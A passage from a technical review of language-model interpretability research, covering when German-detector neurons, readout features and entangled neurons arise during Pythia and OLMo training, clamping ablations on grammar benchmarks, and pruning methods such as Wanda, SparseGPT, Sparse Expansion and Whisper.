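| 100 | 90,000 | Fixing it raises the loss on German text by more than 10% |

The German neuron takes part in what Quirke and colleagues call a contextual n-gram circuit. Neurons in later layers recognize common German sequences of tokens and predict how they continue, but only if the German neuron is active. The model could already predict many three-token sequences at around step 512, without the German neuron. Until step 20,000, holding the neuron's activation fixed barely affected those predictions, but by the end of training it more than doubled their loss. Quirke and colleagues selected sequences for which this neuron matters, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to German text in general.

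The model's predictions of these sequences hardly improved while the dependence grew, so it is hard to explain why the circuit forms. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that it reduces interference. A model has to store very many rare token sequences, which makes them good candidates for superposition. Unrelated English text could then partly activate a German sequence, and requiring the German neuron to be active would suppress such errors. If this is right, the model continues to reorganize overlapping features long after step 20,000.

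Anyone who modifies unusual neurons early in training risks choosing temporary detectors. A researcher who picked out the German neurons at step 512 would mostly have picked neurons that soon stopped detecting German. Fixing the activation of most of the 229 neurons also had no noticeable effect on the loss. Quirke and colleagues didn't compute WD, so it is unclear whether entangled neurons are equally short-lived.

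The German detectors, the German sequences and much of the model's general ability to predict text all appeared around the same checkpoint. Because the learning rate was still rising at that point, the researchers think the warm-up may partly explain the timing.

### Outputs can lag behind the hidden states

All methods that date a change by the model's predictions depend on the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. Training also changes the readout during this period. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning to Read Out* how much this affects the dates.

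If h is the hidden state and w is the readout's row for a token, the token's score is h · w. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together. The score alone doesn't show which one is responsible. As an invented example, take a hidden state of (2, 1) after the words "The keys to the cabinet":

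| Readout | Row for "is" | Row for "are" | Score for "is" | Score for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Late | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The model switches from the wrong verb to the right one even though its hidden state stays the same. He et al. show a real case with this prompt in Pythia-1B. At step 1,000, the model's readout scores "is" higher than "are", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state gives "are" the higher score.

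To date the readout's development, they fitted a crosscoder to its weights instead of the model's activations. Each token has one row in the readout at every checkpoint, so the method needs no text. They applied it to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. They combined six measures of change, such as how far the feature directions rotate.

In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This peak was stronger than expected if the six measures had changed at unrelated times (p = 0.005 in the two smaller models and 0.04 in the largest). On simpler measures that use no dictionary, the largest change came slightly earlier, at step 256 or 512. The readout also began to group words by meaning. In Pythia-160M, a classifier could identify all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns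 for animals, from the readout's rows by step 1,000.

The types of feature such a dictionary finds depend on which checkpoints it includes. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout features peaked early and then faded. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Ge and colleagues' features from the untrained model could also depend on the choice of checkpoints.

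He and colleagues then compared what the hidden states contain with what the model predicts. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the last hidden state could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers did little better than chance.

A slow readout can't fully explain this delay, because the readouts from other intermediate checkpoints also performed at chance on the hidden states from step 512. The information was in those hidden states, but not yet along directions that any of these readouts used, so the hidden states had to change too.

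The readout did lag behind the hidden states in predicting ordinary text. When He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 with its readout from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50 nats, which cuts perplexity to less than a quarter. With hidden states from step 512, the loss fell by only 0.15 nats.

### Changing how fast the readout learns

He and colleagues also tested whether the readout's learning speed affects these dates. They trained four models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, all from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate. The fourth used the normal rate but a warm-up of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

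| Readout learning rate | Step at which the median readout feature peaks | Step by which the gap between probe and output closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4× | 32 | 1,024 |

Here the probe and the model each had to predict how common the next token is, not which verb is correct. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's. At the end of training, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing the models only early in training would therefore have greatly exaggerated the benefit of the faster readout.

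Halving the warm-up didn't change the step at which the median feature peaked, but this doesn't rule out an effect. Halving a linear warm-up doubles the learning rate at each of these early steps. Quadrupling the readout's learning rate only halved the peak step, so if the same pattern holds, doubling the rate would move the peak by a factor of about 1.4. That shift is too small to detect reliably with checkpoints a factor of two apart.

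The experiment shows that a training setting can shift when a change in the readout happens without much effect on the finished model. But it had only one run per setting. The readout also contains about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect on timing may be weaker in larger models.

A date based on behaviour therefore shows when the model could express something, but the underlying structure may have formed earlier. In Pythia-1B, grammar accuracy rose between steps 64 and 2,000, a period that includes the readout's reorganization. Bayazit and colleagues' relative indirect effects also depend on the readout, because they measure changes in the model's predictions. WD and the decoder norms of Ge and colleagues' crosscoder avoid this problem because both are based on activity inside the model.

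Probes can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding information that the model doesn't use yet. The German neuron, for example, detected the language well at step 3,000 but had little effect on predictions at step 10,000. Dating a capability therefore requires a probe, the model's own output and a test that removes the structure in question. The probe should also be run on the untrained model, because probes can read some properties from random weights.

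### How the dates compare

The start of feature formation, the German detectors and the readout all date to between about steps 500 and 2,000. Entangled neurons are visible by step 5,000, so they could be part of the same reorganization, but nobody has measured WD and features together at these checkpoints.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because most of them use Pythia models, which share training text, warm-up and checkpoint spacing. In OLMo-1B, grammar improved and the activity changed at around 2 to 4 billion tokens, close to the Pythia dates. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or roughly 38 to 118 billion tokens. That is many more tokens than in Pythia, but a similar share (1% to 3%) of a much longer run. The OLMo-2-7B peak wasn't clearly stronger than chance (p = 0.12), so we can't tell from it whether such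 changes depend on the number of tokens or on the length of the run.

| Method | Source | What it dates | Pythia steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WD in the second MLP block of Pythia-1.4B | Sawmya, Kong and colleagues | Future Wasserstein neurons already stand out | By 5,000 |
| WD in models of several sizes | Kong and colleagues | The group is clearly distinct in most models | By 25,000 |
| Crosscoder on a middle layer | Ge and colleagues | Most new features begin to form | About 1,000 |
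| Series of linked autoencoders | Xu and colleagues | Examples of concept features still forming | 5,000 to 11,000 |
| Autoencoder from the final checkpoint | Sawmya, Adler and Shavit | Activity begins to match the final features | 5,000 to 40,000 |
| Grammar accuracy and similarity of activity | Bayazit and colleagues | The model learns to choose the correct verb | 64 to 2,000 |
| Classifiers on single neurons | Quirke and colleagues | German detectors appear, and most then disappear | About 512, then by 5,000 |
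| Fixing the German neuron | Quirke and colleagues | Predictions of selected German sequences come to depend on it | After 20,000 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | He and colleagues | Singular and plural subjects can be told apart | By 512 |
| Crosscoder on the readout's weights | He and colleagues | The readout reorganizes | 512 to 1,600 |

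## Testing what the early entangled neurons do

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *The Sparsity Whisperer* that entangled neurons are unusually hard to prune. A model without them might compress better, but models may also use these neurons for something. In their work on negative pre-activations, Kong and colleagues disabled part of what these neurons do, both in finished models and at Pythia checkpoints, and found that some grammar scores collapsed. These experiments don't show whether a model could learn the same grammar without such neurons.

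### Removing only the negative side

In each layer, Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the highest WD and set their negative pre-activations to zero, leaving positive ones unchanged:

a′ = max(a, 0)

In Llama 3.1 8B, this "clamping" affects 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each W_gate matrix. The change looks minor because the SiLU function that follows already shrinks negative numbers. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, −3 into −0.14 and −6 into −0.01, and its output never falls below about −0.28. Clamping makes all of these outputs exactly zero.

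Clamping 2% of the neurons in each layer nevertheless doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Clamping the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model that predicts text badly may also do badly on grammar tests, so the group needed a control with equal overall damage. They clamped the neurons with the lowest WD, adding more until perplexity matched that of the 1% ablation. This took about 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. For the benchmarks they used 40% in Llama, so that control probably did slightly more overall damage than the ablation. This makes Llama's grammar result slightly more convincing and its result on other tasks slightly less convincing.

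### Grammar and other tasks

The two grammar benchmarks consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher total probability, so random guessing scores 50% on average. *BLiMP* (2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers a wide range of English grammar. TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) has about 350,000 pairs but covers only three areas: subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context.

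Kong and colleagues also used eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a simple average across these eight tests.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | Top 1% by WD clamped | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
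| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | Eight other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Clamping a random 1% of neurons changed the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points. Kong and colleagues call the overall pattern a double dissociation because the high-WD neurons matter more for grammar and the low-WD neurons matter more for other abilities.

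On TSE, the ablation costs Llama 29 of the 34 points by which it beat guessing, while the control scores slightly higher than the unmodified model. The drop on BLiMP is much smaller. Llama loses 3.7 points, about the same as its average loss on the eight other tests (3.9 points), so the ablation isn't especially harmful to grammar as measured by BLiMP. The loss is most specific to grammar in Mistral, which drops 5.4 points on BLiMP and only 1 point on the other tests.

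Qwen fits the pattern least well. Its TSE score falls by 6.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the control, but the two interventions lower its scores on the other tests by about the same amount. Qwen may use more neurons for grammar, or rely less on their negative side.

Kong and colleagues also found that in Llama, compared with the control, the ablation worsened predictions of determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation more than predictions of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This suggests that the negative side of these neurons helps the model predict function words. Grammar tests depend heavily on such words, while science questions depend more on content words.

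Some TSE pairs differ only in their opening word, such as "No guests have ever complained" and the ungrammatical "Most guests have ever complained". The score compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so an ablation that makes "no" less likely at the start of a sentence can lower accuracy even if the model can still predict where "ever" belongs. Clamping just the first four layers of Llama raised the error on this kind of grammar by 20%, more than on other kinds. Comparing only the probability of "ever" after each opening would show how much of this increase comes from a loss of grammar.

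The early layers were the most sensitive on BLiMP too, particularly for subject-verb agreement and for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can infer. The damage also grew as the group clamped more layers.

### A neuron that separates "for" from "the"

Neuron 5176, in the second MLP block of Pythia-1.4B, illustrates what clamping removes. Kong and colleagues looked at the ten token pairs it separates most and found mostly function words. One pair is "for" and "the", which the neuron maps to very different values although their input vectors are fairly similar.

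In eight of the ten pairs, including "for" and "the", the neuron's output was negative for both words, but by different amounts. One might have expected a positive output for one word and a negative output for the other.

GELU preserves some of this difference, turning −0.5 into −0.15 and −3 into almost zero. But its output falls and then rises as the input drops further below zero, so inputs of −0.3 and −1.4 both come out at about −0.11. MD, which uses the values before GELU, can therefore overstate how well later layers can tell two inputs apart.

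Clamping affects a pair of outputs differently depending on their signs. The made-up values below show the distance between the two outputs after GELU. The last column shows the distance under another intervention, which reverses the sign of negative outputs.

| Pre-activations | Normal distance | Negatives set to zero | Negatives reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 and −3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
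| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Clamping erases the difference between two negative values but leaves much or all of the difference between a positive and a negative one. When Kong and colleagues clamped Llama one layer at a time, clamping the layers with more negative-negative pairs reduced grammatical accuracy more. They treat this correlation as only suggestive, because clamping affects those pairs most.

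Llama also has fewer such pairs than Pythia. In most of Llama's strongly separated pairs, one output is positive and the other is negative. The mechanism in neuron 5176 may therefore not cause Llama's collapse on TSE.

### Reversing the sign

The sign-reversal experiment partly addresses this problem. Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative outputs of the 2% of neurons with the highest WD in each layer, and perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversal doesn't change the size of the outputs, so they conclude that the sign carries essential information. Reversal also keeps negative-negative pairs just as far apart, so the damage can't come from merging them.

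But this also weakens the case that lost separation explains the damage from clamping. If a model fails while its negative-negative pairs remain separate, something else must also cause damage. One candidate is a shift in the average output. Suppose a neuron in Pythia has a pre-activation of about −0.8 on most tokens. Its output after GELU is about −0.17 on those tokens, and later layers have adapted to that value. Clamping changes it to 0, and reversal changes it to 0.17, twice as large a shift. Both give later layers unfamiliar input, even if the neuron's output barely varies among those tokens.

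Replacing all of a neuron's negative outputs with their average would test this, because it would erase the differences between them while leaving the overall average unchanged. Kong and colleagues tried two other modifications. Applying ReLU only to positive inputs made very little difference. Setting positive pre-activations to zero raised perplexity more than clamping the negative ones. They report only perplexity for all these variants, so the sign-reversal result doesn't show anything specific about grammar.

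### The same ablation at different checkpoints

Kong and colleagues repeated the clamping at successive checkpoints to see when Pythia-1.4B comes to depend on these neurons. This time they clamped the top 5% of neurons by WD, using the same group at every checkpoint. As the group's average WD grew, clamping it lowered accuracy on BLiMP and TSE by more. The drop in accuracy from clamping random neurons or the matched control showed little or no relation to WD.

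This is better evidence than similar dates because it involves an intervention. But the damage could grow during training even if the model's dependence on the neurons stayed the same, since an early checkpoint has little grammar to lose. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M were still no better than guessing at subject-verb agreement at step 512.

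Suppose that the ablation always removes half of the accuracy above 50%:

| Accuracy before clamping | Accuracy after clamping | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 52% | 2 points |
| 84% | 67% | 17 points |

The better model loses more than eight times as much accuracy, although both models depend on the neurons to the same degree. Kong and colleagues also found that WD and TSE accuracy rise together during training, so a plot of damage against WD partly reflects how much accuracy the model has to lose. The controls don't correct for this, because they do little grammatical damage even to a good model. A simple correction would be to divide each loss by how far the model's accuracy is above 50%.

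The bias towards negative-negative pairs also applies here. These pairs become more common early in training, so the same intervention merges more of them at later checkpoints.

A fairer comparison would use only checkpoints after the model has learned the grammar. Yao and colleagues show that a lot still changes inside the model in this period. In Pythia-1B, accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. At first, two attention heads in the same late layer carried the subject's number, singular or plural, to the verb's position. By step 18,000, a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

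The number of neurons involved also tended to fall. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject's position that accounted for at least half of the model's choice of verb. In Pythia-1B, the group they found had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, but 41 at step 50,000.

So a model can move a grammatical skill to other components without getting better at it. A similar shift could explain why clamping Wasserstein neurons does more damage as training continues. Pythia-1.4B may have first learned some grammar in other components and later come to rely on these neurons.

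Other evidence suggests that a few neurons can account for much of a grammatical skill. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head account for about 80% of the effect in the fully trained Pythia-1B. Both groups searched for neurons that affect agreement, while Kong and colleagues chose theirs by the shape of the output distribution alone, which makes their large TSE effect more surprising. The two kinds of neuron may not be the same, however. The 10 neurons at the subject's position in the Pythia-1B circuit activate strongly for plural nouns, and Yao and colleagues did not measure WD.

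### Relying on a neuron and needing it to learn

An ablation shows what a trained model relies on but not what it needed to learn, because other parts of the network may have adapted to a component that training could have done without. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. BERT develops attention heads that connect grammatically related words, and its grammar scores rise soon afterwards. To test whether BERT needs these heads, the researchers penalized attention between related words during training.

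| Penalty | Loss after 100,000 steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| First 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With the penalty on throughout, the model still scored well above 0.5, so it learned part of the grammar in another way. A brief early penalty did no harm and lowered the loss slightly, though this advantage faded with longer training. The models turned out worst when the researchers removed the penalty just as the model was picking up an alternative strategy.

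Ablating neurons in a finished image network can also make a type of neuron look less important than it was during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. These neurons become common during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then partly recede in the early and middle layers. Removing them from those layers after training does less damage than removing random neurons. But strongly penalizing them from the start of training clearly reduced accuracy, while applying the same penalty from the second epoch onwards had little effect.

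Removing entangled neurons from a finished model is therefore a poor way to estimate how much harm it would do to prevent them from forming. Prevention could do less harm if the model learns grammar another way, or it could interfere with something the model needs only early in training.

### Models trained without negative outputs

Training with ReLU comes closest to running the clamping experiment during training, because ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero in every neuron from step 0. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained models with ReLU and with SiLU. At 1.5 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.161 for ReLU and 2.122 for SiLU. At 3 billion, it was 2.043 for ReLU and 1.974 for SiLU. ReLU's perplexity was therefore about 4% higher at the smaller size and 7% higher at the larger, whereas clamping 2% of the neurons in a finished Llama model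 doubled its perplexity.

Other comparisons also found small differences. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), models with 1.3 billion parameters performed very similarly with ReLU, SiLU and GELU. *Training nGPT* (2026) used squared ReLU, which, like ReLU, is zero for negative inputs, and found that training loss differed by up to 1% from that of a gated SiLU block.

A model can also adapt to a new activation function late in training. When Lomeli and colleagues switched from SiLU to ReLU for the last 5% to 20% of training, the loss jumped and then recovered quickly, so much of the damage from suddenly removing SiLU's negative outputs was temporary. The resulting models were no better than those trained with ReLU throughout.

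None of these comparisons included a grammar test like BLiMP or TSE, so they could have missed a larger difference in grammar than the small difference in loss suggests. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) used BLiMP to test a model with 125 million parameters. Oskin replaced some GELU units with units that multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, so their outputs are never negative. The model matched the perplexity of an ordinary one but scored slightly lower on BLiMP, mainly on quantifiers and words such as "ever". Most of its units still used GELU, so it could have kept using negative outputs for grammar. Adding units with a short memory of earlier tokens closed the BLiMP gap after one epoch and halved it after two, which suggests the missing negative outputs were not the main cause.

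Kong and colleagues write that ReLU models must learn grammar through a different mechanism. But these models can still have entangled neurons. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, they found neurons whose pre-activations were far from Gaussian, with less of the unusual structure on the negative side. A ReLU neuron could separate "for" from "the" by outputting 0.5 for one and 3 for the other. A model can therefore predict text well without negative outputs, but it may still need neurons that separate similar inputs.

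## Pruning a model that has entangled neurons

Unlike clamping, which removes a neuron's negative outputs, pruning removes some of its weights, and the remaining weights have to approximate its original outputs. Researchers have tried several ways to limit the damage pruning does to entangled neurons. Most of the methods below are one-shot, meaning they prune a trained model using a small sample of text, called calibration data, and don't retrain it afterwards.

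### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight that neuron i gives to input j, its score is |Wᵢⱼ|. This ignores the fact that some inputs to a layer are much larger than others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Wanda that includes the inputs:

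|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Xⱼ contains the values of input j on all calibration tokens, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A small weight can therefore rank above a larger one if its input is large enough.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also adjust a neuron's remaining weights to make up for each weight they remove. Their score is

Wᵢⱼ² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Each column of X is the input vector for one token, so the matrix XXᵀ describes how large the inputs are and how they vary together. It is called the Hessian because it gives the curvature of the squared error. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The score estimates the squared error left after the best adjustment of the other weights. Sun and colleagues point out that it reduces to the square of Wanda's score if one ignores λ and the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ.

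Take a neuron with weights (1, 2) and two calibration tokens, A = (10, 2) and B = (10, 1). Its outputs are 14 and 12, and one of the two weights has to go:

| Method | Score of weight 1 | Score of weight 2 | Weights afterwards | Outputs for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | | (1, 2) | 14, 12 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) | 4, 2 |
| Wanda | 14.1 | 4.5 | (1, 0) | 10, 10 |
| SparseGPT (λ = 0) | 20 | 2 | (1.3, 0) | 13, 13 |

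Magnitude pruning causes by far the largest error. Wanda and SparseGPT both keep the weight on the large input, and SparseGPT also raises it to 1.3, which restores the neuron's average output of 13. But both methods remove the only weight that distinguishes A from B.

Magnitude pruning also fails in real models. Frantar and Alistarh found that it collapses above 30% sparsity in OPT-175B, while SparseGPT reached 60% with little loss. Wanda usually comes close to SparseGPT at 50% sparsity and takes much less computation.

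Wanda removes the same share of weights from every neuron. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove across all the neurons of a matrix, 128 input columns at a time, so some neurons can lose more weights than others.

### Sparsifying 3% of the neurons

To test how sensitive entangled neurons are to pruning, Sawmya and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove weights from only 3% of the neurons in each MLP matrix of Llama-3-8B, leaving the rest of the model intact. They compared the neurons with the highest WD against groups of the same size chosen at random or by mean output, output variance or average weight size. Pruning the high-WD neurons raised perplexity the most, and the gap widened as they removed more weights. Pruning random neurons raised perplexity far less.

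Pruning the high-WD neurons to 95% sparsity made performance collapse, although it removed only 2.85% of the MLP weights. The model also did much worse on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Pruning random neurons to the same degree caused no such collapse and left most of the model's abilities intact.

This could happen because an entangled neuron is harder to reproduce with few weights, or because the model depends on it so much that even a small error does a lot of harm. The clamping experiments support the second explanation. In support of the first, Sawmya and colleagues show that SparseGPT at 90% sparsity reproduces the outputs of a random neuron in Llama-2-7B well but those of an entangled neuron badly. They also found that the outputs of high-WD neurons in Pythia-1.4B become more Gaussian as pruning removes weights, so these neurons lose the irregular distribution that set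 them apart. One could distinguish between the two explanations by adding noise of the same relative size to the outputs of entangled and random neurons and comparing the rise in perplexity.

SparseGPT makes the problem slightly worse by pruning the most entangled neurons more than average. When Sawmya and colleagues pruned the second W_up matrix of Pythia-1.4B to 80% sparsity, the top 3% of neurons by WD ended up 6% sparser than average, keeping roughly 15% of their weights instead of 20%. This is partly because their weights are slightly smaller than average, which lowers their scores.

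### Keeping entangled neurons dense

An obvious remedy is to leave these neurons alone and prune the others harder. Sawmya and colleagues tried this in Llama-2-7B, keeping the overall sparsity fixed. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Neurons kept dense | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.219 | 7.420 | 12.73 | 33.26 | 366.0 |
| Top 3% by WD | 6.259 | 8.023 | 14.70 | 40.40 | 395.7 |
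| Top 5% | 6.345 | 8.131 | 16.03 | 46.67 | 629.5 |
| Top 7% | 6.366 | 8.547 | 17.37 | 61.95 | 978.3 |
| Top 10% | 6.522 | 9.232 | 19.48 | 79.53 | 8,066 |

Protecting the most entangled neurons from pruning made the model worse in every case, and protecting more of them made it worse still. At 80% overall sparsity, keeping 3% of neurons dense leaves the other 97% with 17.5% of their weights instead of 20%, a loss of about an eighth. Each protected neuron keeps five times as many weights as it otherwise would, including many it did not need. Enlarging the protected group also adds neurons that are less and less entangled. The value of 8,066 is a special case because, at 90% sparsity with 10% of neurons dense, all the other neurons lose every weight.

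Full protection did more harm than good in the experiment, but partial protection might still work. If the top 3% of neurons were at 70% sparsity in a model with 80% overall, the others would need only 80.3%. Sawmya and colleagues report no such intermediate setting, nor a control in which a random 3% of neurons stay dense. That control would show whether WD at least identifies the neurons most worth protecting.

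### One pruned copy for each kind of input

Sawmya and colleagues then tried giving each neuron several sparse versions. Their method, Sparse Expansion, works on one MLP matrix at a time:

1. Run calibration text through the model and collect the matrix's input vectors.
2. Group similar vectors into clusters, usually 16.
3. Make a copy of the matrix for each cluster and prune it with SparseGPT, using only the inputs in that cluster.
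4. When the model runs, send each token's vector to the copy for its cluster.

In Llama-3-8B, applying Sparse Expansion to the pruned 3% of neurons recovered much of the lost performance for the high-WD neurons and less for the random ones, which had lost less to begin with. For the two neurons from Llama-2-7B at 90% sparsity, Sparse Expansion improved on SparseGPT by 18% for the random neuron and by 77% for the entangled one. In Pythia-1.4B, WD predicted a neuron's improvement better than the mean or variance of its outputs did. The number of Gaussian curves needed to describe the output distribution had almost no predictive value, so the improvement doesn't simply depend on how many peaks the distribution has.

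Sawmya and colleagues describe the effect as disentangling the neurons, but a cluster's copy of an entangled neuron often still has to separate the same pairs of inputs, because clustering puts similar inputs together. The copy no longer has to handle the large differences between clusters, so it can use its remaining weights for the small differences within its own cluster. This could explain why MD within clusters fell much less than WD.

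Nearly all neurons improved, which the researchers take as a sign that every neuron is entangled to some extent. A simpler explanation is that any neuron is easier to approximate over a narrower range of inputs. Their measurements in Pythia-1.4B also fit this explanation. Inputs vary along fewer directions within a cluster, and a pruned copy's minimum error was lower when there were fewer directions to cover. The larger gain for high-WD neurons is better evidence about entanglement than the general improvement.

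Sparse Expansion needs a lot of memory. Sixteen pruned copies of a weight matrix at 50% sparsity have eight times as many nonzero weights as the original, and even at 90% sparsity they have 1.6 times as many. Computation stays low because each token uses only one copy. Fewer copies would save memory, but two gave very little benefit, and each doubling after that lowered perplexity by a similar amount. On Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity, perplexity was 5.58 with 16 copies, compared with 5.71 for SparseGPT and 5.12 for the unpruned model. Sawmya and colleagues consider the method impractical without further work and use it mainly to study neurons.

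### Preserving differences between outputs

In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong and colleagues changed what pruning tries to preserve, which adds nothing to the model's size. Let E be the original weight matrix minus the pruned one, and eᵢ its row for neuron i. SparseGPT tries to minimize the total squared error in the layer's outputs:

‖EX‖² = Σᵢ eᵢ XXᵀ eᵢᵀ

The inputs enter this formula only through XXᵀ. Now suppose the goal is to preserve the difference between the outputs for two inputs x and x′. The error in that difference is E(x − x′). Kong and colleagues pair each calibration token with a random one from the same text sequence and collect the differences x − x′ in a matrix ΔX. The new objective is

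‖EΔX‖² = Σᵢ eᵢ ΔXΔXᵀ eᵢᵀ

It has the same form as before, with ΔXΔXᵀ in place of XXᵀ, so SparseGPT's procedure still works with the new Hessian. This is the basis of Whisper. A simpler method, Wisp, ignores the off-diagonal entries and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, which gives Wanda's score with differences instead of inputs:

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖ΔXⱼ‖₂

In the example with weights (1, 2), the tokens A and B differ by (0, 1). The first weight contributes nothing to the difference between their outputs, so its Wisp score is 0 and Wisp removes it. The outputs become 4 and 2, which are still 2 apart, but their average has dropped from 13 to 3.

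Random pairs turn out to be a roundabout way of subtracting the average. For a single input, the mean of (x − x′)² over random pairs is twice the variance. For a whole layer, with s tokens, an average input x̄ and a matrix X_c of inputs from which x̄ has been subtracted, the expected Hessian is

2(XXᵀ − s x̄x̄ᵀ) = 2X_cX_cᵀ

This is proportional to the centred covariance of the inputs, and the factor of 2 doesn't affect which weights get the lowest scores. Kong and colleagues also ran both methods with the average subtracted directly, which changed perplexity on Llama 2 7B at 65% sparsity from 14.61 to 14.56 for Wisp and from 9.46 to 9.45 for Whisper.

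The ordinary objective can also be split into two parts:

‖EX‖² = ‖EX_c‖² + s‖Ex̄‖²

The first part is the error in how a neuron's output varies, and the second is the error in its average. Differences between outputs depend only on the first. Ignoring the second completely is risky, as the drop from 13 to 3 shows, so Whisper mixes in a little of the ordinary Hessian H = XXᵀ:

H̃ = 0.01 H + 0.99 (μ/μ_Δ) ΔXΔXᵀ

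Here μ and μ_Δ are the average diagonal entries of the two matrices, and their ratio puts both matrices on the same scale. In effect, Whisper gives errors in the average at most 1% of the weight it gives errors in the variation. When Kong and colleagues reduced the ordinary Hessian's share below about 0.1%, perplexity rose again.

Wisp+ is closer to the idea of entanglement because it treats each neuron separately. For every pair of inputs, it divides the difference between the neuron's outputs by the distance between the inputs, and keeps the 0.5% of pairs with the highest ratios. A weight's score is its absolute value times the average absolute difference in its input over those pairs. A weight therefore gets a high score if it helps the neuron make its sharpest distinctions. Like Wanda, Wisp+ doesn't adjust the remaining weights.

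Kong and colleagues use the new scores only for W_up and W_gate, where Wasserstein neurons are most common, and keep Wanda or SparseGPT for the rest of the model. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, which is 5.12 without pruning. At 2:4 sparsity, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, a pattern that some chips can process faster.

| Method | Adjusts remaining weights | 50% sparsity | 2:4 sparsity | 65% sparsity |
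|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | No | 6.31 | 10.53 | 18.81 |
| Wisp | No | 6.25 | 9.52 | 14.61 |
| Wisp+ | No | 6.25 | 9.20 | 13.17 |
| SparseGPT | Yes | 6.09 | 8.18 | 10.64 |
| Whisper | Yes | 6.04 | 7.56 | 9.46 |

At 65% sparsity, Wisp+ removes 41% of the rise in perplexity that Wanda causes, and Whisper removes 21% of the rise that SparseGPT causes. At 50% sparsity, there is little room for improvement. The methods ranked in much the same order in other Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models up to 405 billion parameters, and in Mistral, Qwen3 and Granite models.

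Benchmark scores recovered less than perplexity did. The unpruned Llama 2 7B averages 53.2% on six tests. Pruned to 65% sparsity, the model averages 38.4% with SparseGPT and 39.7% with Whisper, so lower perplexity doesn't mean the pruned model has regained most of its abilities.

### How much of the gain comes from entangled neurons

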